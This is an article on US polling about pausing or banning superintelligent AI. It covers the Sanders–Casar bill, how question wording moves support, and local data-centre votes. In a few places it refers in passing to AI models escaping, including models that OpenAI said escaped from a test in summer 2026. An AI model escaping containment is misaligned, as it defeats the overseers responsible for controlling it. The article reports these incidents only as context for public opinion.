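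The two organisations also drew on different panels. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults from Prolific's online panel and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the US population. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared responses to the same survey from Prolific and from a sample built to match the census more closely. Support for banning sentient AI was 57 per cent on Prolific and 66 per cent in the other sample. Prolific's users saw less risk in AI even after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and politics. A nine-point gap could account for the whole difference between Rethink Priorities and YouGov, so comparing their polls doesn't isolate the effect of wording. To do that, a pollster would have to randomly assign the two versions to people from the same panel.

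#### Opinions formed on the spot

Rethink Priorities warned that its survey might have recorded "pseudo-opinions", which people form only because someone has asked them a question. In the classic demonstration, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area in 1978 about a fictitious law, the Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third gave an opinion on it.

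Polling in 2023 suggested that many people hadn't thought much about AI risk. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Only 4 per cent picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42 per cent picked nuclear war. People who have thought so little about the subject could easily support a pause in one poll and reject it in the next.

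Americans have heard far more about AI since then. In Quinnipiac's poll of September 2026, 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems might threaten human survival. Fewer people now probably make up an opinion about AI itself when asked, but they may not have considered whether a pause should end when a regulator issues rules. Opinions on the details of S. 5493 could still change quickly once people hear the arguments.

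### A balanced version of the Data for Progress question

A pollster could test support for the Sanders–Casar proposal more fairly by asking about its two main parts separately. The pollster could also randomize the order of the two parts and of the answer options.

> Some companies are trying to build AI that would outperform people at most kinds of mental work. Supporters of a permanent ban say that people might lose control of such AI. Opponents say that it could bring medical and scientific advances, and that other countries might build it first. Should US law forbid companies to build it, should it allow them to, or do you have no opinion?

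> Congress could stop companies from training AI models above a certain size until a new federal regulator has issued safety rules, which could take a year or more. Supporters say this would prevent accidents while officials write the rules. Opponents say it would delay useful products and let other countries catch up. Should Congress stop this training for now, should it let the training continue, or do you have no opinion?

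Asking about the parts separately would probably reduce support for the permanent ban most, because just under half of the cautious group in Bryson Gillette's poll chose "never". The effect on support for the pause is harder to predict, because the pause would lose people who backed the package only for the ban but gain people who rejected the package because the ban was permanent.

The opposing arguments would probably lower support for both parts. The drop could be close to zero, as in YouGov's experiment, or several points. It might be larger in 2026 than in 2023 because the arguments include foreign competition, and CBS News found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Telling people that the pause could last a year or more would probably also lower support for it.

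Offering both sides as answers would make it harder for people to agree out of habit, which should also take a few points off support. It would also avoid a known problem with wording. In an experiment the researcher Donald Rugg published in 1941, 54 per cent of Americans said the country should forbid speeches against democracy, but 75 per cent said it should not allow them. The two policies are the same, but "forbid" sounds harsher. A pollster who used only "ban" might therefore understate support, while one who asked whether companies "should be allowed" to build superintelligence might overstate it.

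Offering an explicit "no opinion" answer would reduce both support for a ban and opposition to it. Describing the technology in plain words could raise support. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 72 per cent of people who knew most about AI's abilities wanted superhuman AI never developed or delayed until it was safe, compared with 49 per cent of those who knew least. Better-informed people also differ in other ways, such as education, so a short description might not have the same effect.

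The new version also leaves out the bill's sponsors. If the original named Sanders, removing his name would probably raise support among Republicans and lower it among Democrats. With all the changes, more people would probably still support the pause than oppose it, but the permanent ban could lose its majority.

### Whether support has grown

Pollsters can reliably measure a change in opinion only by repeating a question word for word. Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after that summer's escapes, it was 53 per cent.

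최 reports in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* that the September poll questioned 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The margin on the difference from March is about 4.8 points, so the 2-point fall could easily be due to chance, but the earlier 11-point rise is too large to dismiss as chance. Americans therefore became more pessimistic before the summer incidents, and the incidents had no visible effect on this measure. They may still have affected narrower opinions, since someone can worry more about losing control of AI without expecting it to make their own daily life worse.

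Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 65 to 72 per cent over the same months. 최 links this opposition to electricity prices and job losses. The rise is consistent with the public turning against the industry, but it is poor evidence that the escapes made people favour a ban on superintelligence.

The longest polling series on a ban concerns sentient AI. In the Sentience Institute's main survey, support for forbidding its development was 58 per cent in 2021, 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in late 2024. With roughly a thousand people in each wave, the margin of error on the difference between two waves is 4 to 5 points. Either 4-point increase could be due to chance, but the 8-point rise probably isn't. Pauketat and colleagues advise caution about interpreting the trends. The series also ends well before summer 2026, and a system could be superintelligent without being sentient.

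#### Why questions about the pace of AI do not form a trend

Many polls ask whether AI is moving too fast, but comparing their results by date may be misleading. The Sentience Institute found 49 per cent for "too fast" in 2023. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found 64 per cent, with 27 per cent calling the pace about right and 8 per cent too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The later figure for "too fast" is 15 points higher.

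Much of the rise in "too fast" answers comes from people who were unsure. They made up 19 per cent of the Sentience Institute's sample, while AP-NORC's three answers leave only about 1 per cent of its sample unaccounted for. Among people who chose one of the three speeds, "too fast" rose from about 60 to 65 per cent, which could easily result from differences between the samples.

Polls from 2026 alone vary almost as much. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57 per cent of 6,594 web respondents chose "too fast" and 15 per cent weren't sure. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the "too fast" figure at 71 per cent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Leaving out the unsure raises Blue Rose's figure to 67 per cent, slightly above AP-NORC's after the summer. Comparing AP-NORC's figure with the May poll would suggest that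 the incidents had reassured people, but comparing it with Blue Rose's published figure would suggest that they had worried people.

Party differences are also hard to compare across polls. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that support for a pause did not vary with political identity. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. A partisan gap may be opening as Trump attacks the idea of a slowdown, but people can think AI is developing too fast without supporting a pause. The gap between the parties on the Sanders–Casar proposal is much smaller, at 9 points, even though two left-wing politicians wrote it.

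None of these repeated questions covers a ban on superintelligence both before and after the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute already has answers from 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, so it could make this comparison by having Bryson Gillette ask the same questions again, with the same descriptions, answer options and recruitment, and publishing the results whatever they are.

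## What people choose when a ban has rivals or costs

People who support a ban in a poll have usually compared it only with doing nothing. Congress has other options, such as mandatory safety standards, and a ban might delay new medicines or help China take the lead in AI. Someone who supports a ban when asked about it alone may therefore still prefer another policy, or change their mind after learning about the ban's possible drawbacks.

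### The AI Policy Institute's forced choices

A forced choice makes the respondent pick between two or more stated policies. The AI Policy Institute used this format for its main questions when it polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, several weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Three of the questions paired off the same three policies:

- **No regulation.** Developers would face no additional rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
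- **Regulatory guardrails**, which the institute also calls standards. Companies would have to put safety and security measures in their most advanced models, "including preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control".
- **A ban.** Building AI more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until more research had proved it safe.

The third policy amounts to a pause, so it is closer to the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill than to the bill's prohibition on superintelligence. None of the forced choices offered a permanent ban.

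| Choice | Result (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78–8 | 14 |
| Standards or a temporary ban | 66–21 | 13 |
| Required or voluntary government review of new models | 65–22 | 14 |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62–24 | 14 |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails, or with no AI rules | 73–6 | 20 |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails, or no new ones | 47–38 | 15 |
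| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 19 |
| No new local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57–21 | 22 |

The AI Policy Institute groups the first six rows together because the option with required safeguards won each time. In the last two rows, the choice was between a prohibition and no rules, and the prohibition won. Democrats preferred the temporary ban to no regulation by 73 to 11 per cent, and Republicans by 56 to 24. But when the alternative was standards, Democrats preferred standards to the ban by 64 to 26, and Republicans by 69 to 18.

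A campaigner could truthfully report either that voters prefer a ban by 63 to 17 per cent or that they reject one by 66 to 21. The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63 per cent more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition. Its data-centre questions support that interpretation. The institute points out that both questions described the local ban in identical words, but support for it fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative included guardrails. If the same people answered both questions, as they apparently did, at least 19 in every 100 dropped their support for the ban when offered a regulated alternative.

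### Whether the standards had a more attractive description

The result, in which binding standards beat every alternative, suits the institute, which campaigns for AI oversight. Its wording probably helped the standards win. It described them as requiring companies to prevent two frightening dangers, one of them bioweapons, as if the rules were sure to work. Its description of the ban used the word "illegal" and named no danger that the ban would avert.

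Neither description mentions a cost. The three questions comparing standards, a ban and no regulation contain no counterarguments, although the institute writes that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached". Respondents did not read that safety tests can miss dangerous abilities, the main reason to prefer a ban, or that a ban could delay useful products, a main reason to oppose one.

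The two policies also overlap. In the same poll, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Since 66 per cent chose standards over a ban, at least 48 per cent must have given both answers. These people may see no conflict, because a rule that models must not be able to evade human control would stop any company that couldn't meet it. If no company can meet it yet, the standards would in effect pause work on the most powerful models.

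Respondents could not choose both policies, although the Sanders–Casar bill combines them. Some of the 66 per cent might support a pause followed by standards. The result therefore measures which of the two policies people prefer, but not how many would reject a bill containing both.

Better wording would probably narrow the gap without reversing it. If it moved 10 of every 100 voters from standards to the ban, standards would still lead by 56 to 31. About 23 in 100 would have to switch to produce a tie, which is more than the 21-point gap between "forbid" and "not allow" in Rugg's experiment.

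#### The institute's test of wording

The institute claims that support for oversight persists when the wording of questions changes. It compared answers to eight questions, five forced-choice and three approve-or-oppose. Support ranged from 59 per cent for government testing of models for national security risks to 78 per cent for standards rather than no regulation.

But these questions are about different policies, so a difference between two answers could reflect the policy, the wording or the format. A voter may, for example, want companies to test their models but distrust the government's testers. The eight results show that oversight is popular in many forms, but not how much the 66-to-21 result would change if the ban were described more favorably or the standards less favorably.

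### How 100 voters could give both answers

In September 2026 Data for Progress found 68 per cent support for the Sanders–Casar proposal and 25 per cent opposition, which seems to conflict with the institute's result. The example below shows how the same 100 voters could produce both results. Each voter ranks a ban, compulsory standards and no new rules. When a pollster asks about the ban alone, voters compare it with no new rules.

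| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Ban alone | Standards or ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Ban | Standards | No new rules | Approve | Ban |
| 47 | Standards | Ban | No new rules | Approve | Standards |
| 19 | Standards | No new rules | Ban | Oppose | Standards |
| 6 | No new rules | Ban and standards tied | – | Oppose | Not sure |
| 7 | No opinion | – | – | No opinion | Not sure |

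When asked only about the ban, 68 voters (21 + 47) approve and 25 (19 + 6) oppose it. When made to choose between the ban and standards, 66 (47 + 19) pick standards and 21 pick the ban. The results differ without anyone changing their mind or answering carelessly, because the 47 voters in the second row prefer standards but would accept a ban if the alternative were nothing.

The number in the second row could be somewhat smaller. If all 21 voters who prefer the ban to standards also approve of it, then between 34 and 47 of the 100 voters approve of the ban but prefer standards. The number is 68 − 21 − 13 = 34 if all 13 voters who were unsure in the forced choice approve of the ban, and 47 if none of them do.

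The two polls questioned different people about different policies, so this range is only illustrative. The institute's poll provides more direct evidence. In it, 63 per cent chose the temporary ban over no regulation, but only 21 per cent chose it over standards, and 13 per cent were unsure on the second question. At least 63 − 21 − 13 = 29 per cent of the sample therefore preferred the ban to no regulation but preferred standards to the ban. These voters would count as supporters of a ban in one poll and as opponents in the other.

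These voters' support for S. 5493 would depend on what else Congress was considering. If the only alternative were the voluntary scheme in Trump's June order, most would probably back the bill. If the Frontier Act had a realistic chance of passing, many would prefer it. Opponents of a ban therefore have a reason to offer weaker rules, and its supporters have a reason to persuade voters that those rules would fail.

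### Polls that mention a cost or an objection

Some pollsters mention a drawback of regulation in the question. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Nine per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11 per cent were unsure. Support for maintaining the rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among both Republicans and independents.

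Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works to keep the United States ahead in technology and so had no obvious reason to encourage support for slower development. But the word "maintain" makes the result hard to apply to a ban. It implies that adequate rules already exist and that the alternative is to weaken them, when in 2025 the federal government had few binding rules for frontier models. A respondent who opposed every new restriction could still have chosen to maintain the existing ones. The question was also vague about the length of the delay. "More slowly" might mean that a new model arrives a month late, while a pause under S. 5493 could last years.

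Gallup also found that people wanted different bodies to do different jobs. 54 per cent thought the government should write rules for AI companies, and 53 per cent wanted companies to agree on shared rules. For safety tests before release, 72 per cent chose independent experts, 48 per cent the government and 37 per cent each company (respondents could evidently choose more than one answer). The Sanders–Casar bill would match these preferences better if the new department relied heavily on outside testers.

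#### The University of Maryland's briefings

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025 for *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Before giving their own view, respondents read a briefing on each group of proposals and judged how convincing the arguments for and against were. Experts from both sides had checked that the briefings were accurate and the arguments were the strongest available.

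The main proposals concerned AI that makes decisions about people's lives, for example in health care, banking and hiring. Between 59 and 69 per cent of respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77 and 84 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing. So at least 36 per cent found an argument on each side convincing, since 59 and 77 add up to 136. After weighing the arguments, 79 per cent wanted such programs to pass a government test before use, and 78 per cent wanted the government to be able to audit programs already in use.

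This is good evidence that support for compulsory testing can withstand objections. It is less useful for measuring how much the objections affect support, because every respondent read them. Some respondents may also have called arguments on both sides convincing because of acquiescence bias.

The survey had no question about banning frontier AI. The closest question was about a treaty to ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control, with an international agency to enforce the ban. Between 60 and 64 per cent of respondents found the opposing arguments convincing, including the danger of giving enemies an advantage, but 74 per cent still favoured the treaty, down from 81 per cent in March 2024.

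The treaty result suggests that a large majority can support a ban even after reading that rivals might exploit it. But someone who supports the weapons ban could reasonably hesitate over a ban on superintelligence. People have a clear picture of a machine that kills without orders, and armies that give it up can keep other weapons. Superintelligence is harder to imagine, and its promised benefits, such as cures for diseases, are larger and more widely shared.

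### Questions that mention China

Most Americans want both safety rules and technological leadership. In the Gallup survey, 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 per cent wanted to keep safety rules even if that meant slower development, so at least 59 per cent held both views. They might think the country can slow down and still lead, though only 12 per cent of respondents thought it was pulling ahead of other countries, while 22 per cent thought it was falling behind.

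A poll question about China can present these aims as compatible or require people to choose between them. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) cites a July 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful, controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants strict AI rules, concludes that Americans reject competition with China as a reason to leave AI unregulated.

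The question doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a respondent who feared China had a reason to choose it. A harder question would be whether American companies should stop while Chinese companies continue.

The institute came closest to this in June 2026, when it asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI. Respondents read that opponents feared the standards would slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Fifty-five per cent supported the shared standards and 26 per cent opposed them, while 71 per cent supported a bill requiring safety tests before release and 13 per cent opposed it. Among Republicans, 49 per cent supported the shared standards and 33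 per cent opposed them.

Mentioning China may have caused part of that 16-point drop in support, but the opponents' argument also included foreign influence over American companies, and the policies differed. The same respondents backed controls on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries by 64 to 16 per cent. Voters seem more willing to slow a rival than to accept an agreement that might slow their own country. None of these questions covered a domestic pause that would start before China agreed to one, as the pause in S. 5493 would.

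### Testing several features of a ban at once

A pollster who wanted to know how much China's participation mattered could run a conjoint experiment. Each respondent sees two imaginary laws side by side and picks one. A computer sets each law's features at random, such as whether the pause lasts one year or five, whether China joins, whether violators face fines or prison, and whether the law covers fine-tuning. The respondent then repeats the task with several new pairs.

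Because the features vary independently, the pollster can estimate the effect of each one. If respondents choose a law that China joins over one it does not join 58 per cent of the time, they choose the law without China 42 per cent of the time, so China's participation raises a law's chance of being chosen by 16 percentage points. With 1,000 respondents and five pairs each, the pollster has 5,000 choices to analyse. Respondents also don't have to explain their reasons, which people often do badly.

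In 2013 Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve published a conjoint experiment on a similar problem, global climate agreements, with respondents in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. People preferred agreements that cost their households less, included more countries and imposed a small sanction on countries that missed their targets. If opinion on AI follows the same pattern, a pause that China joined and inspectors could verify would be more popular than one the United States imposed alone. But climate policy has familiar costs, such as higher energy bills, and people may respond differently to the less certain losses from delaying a technology.

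Respondents in a conjoint experiment choose between laws, so a law can win most of its comparisons even if most people would rather have no law. The pollster should therefore also ask whether they would vote for each law. An experiment on S. 5493 would be most informative if it varied the length of the pause, China's participation and the prison terms, because supporters and critics disagree most about those.

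### How much AI matters to voters

Polls on policy rarely measure how much people care. A voter may sincerely support a ban but choose her senator based on food prices, so a senator who opposes the ban would not lose her vote over it. Shortly before the November 2026 elections, about eight in ten registered voters named the economy or the cost of living among their top issues, and about two-thirds named health care and the war in Iran, according to the Associated Press' *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington*. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that AI ranked well behind living costs.

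Two NBC polls seem to conflict on how much data centres matter to voters. In an October poll, only 3 per cent of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In the exit poll, 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

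The gap comes largely from how the polls asked the question. The October poll set AI data centres against every other issue, while the exit poll let voters call several issues major factors. As with the ban and its rivals, most people can consider an issue important even if almost nobody ranks it first. Voters who had to pick one issue in another exit poll chose the economy most often, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026).

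Campaign results are mixed too. Sherrod Brown made opposition to data centres central to his campaign and won his Senate race in Ohio. Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. But it notes that candidates of both parties had turned against them, so the subject no longer set Democrats apart.

People's use of AI is another behaviour to compare with their opinions. Quinnipiac University found that 51 per cent of adults had used AI tools for research by March 2026, up from 37 per cent in April 2025. Expectations of harm also rose over that period. People can consistently use a chatbot and oppose superintelligence, but they would lose something if a pause prevented companies from repairing or improving existing products. A survey question that mentions only future systems leaves out that loss.

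### The local votes on data centres

The closest thing to a public vote on AI came on 3 November 2026, when towns and counties in ten states voted on local data centre measures. Landes repeated an incomplete count of about 33 restrictions passed out of 45 measures. Early the next morning, Engadget reported that six more restrictions were on course to pass, one measure had failed and five places had published no results.

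The complete count is more lopsided. Voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 measures, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) also gives a total of 41. The total depends partly on what a tracker includes. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts zoning referendums, agreements with developers and advisory questions as well as bans. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites a Ballotpedia count of at least 50, which is higher because it covers the whole year.

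Opponents of data centres won every vote but one, often easily. Outright bans passed with 76 per cent of the vote in Urbana, Ohio, and 77 per cent in Hubbard. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the local government approved large industrial projects. Across all the measures, 77 per cent of voters rejected data-centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

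The 77 per cent figure isn't nationally representative, because residents petitioned to put more than half of the measures on the ballot, and people organise petitions where opposition is already strong. But national polls found similar opposition to local data centres, at 75 per cent in a survey Heatmap published in August and slightly less in Quinnipiac's September poll. The votes confirm that this opposition is firm enough to affect elections.

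#### Why the votes say little about superintelligence

The ballot measures on data centres dealt with where companies may build, how much power they may use and who gets a say. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists voters' concerns as energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI development. A resident who votes against a data centre to keep her electricity bill down might be content for a company to build superintelligence in another state. Another might fear superintelligence but vote for the data centre because her town needs the tax revenue.

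Many of the restrictions would not stop frontier training even where they apply. The most common type, according to the National Law Review, was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. A data centre at that limit could run nearly 18,000 of the chips in the earlier examples, which draw 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. In 90 days, those chips could complete about 5.6 × 10^25 operations, more than five times the threshold in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill. Other measures were moratoriums of about 180 days. Even one of the strictest, a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, would still let a company build one with a different cooling system.

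Fear of AI may also have contributed to opposition to local data centres. When Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local data centre for their reasons in March, 72 per cent chose electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. Those were the only reasons listed, so respondents could not choose fear of AI. After the election, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that opposition to local data centres was associated with voters' views of AI in general.

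The AI Policy Institute's data-centre results support the same conclusion. The guardrails that cut support for a local ban by 19 points covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for displaced workers, but not electricity, water or noise. Some opponents of data centres therefore seem to have been worried about what companies would do with the computers inside, although worker retraining may have attracted them as much as protection against extreme risks.

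To separate these motives, a pollster could describe a data centre that used little water, made no noise and whose owner paid for its electricity, then ask opponents whether they would still object to a company using it to train more powerful AI. Those who still objected would be much closer to the voters Sanders and Casar need.
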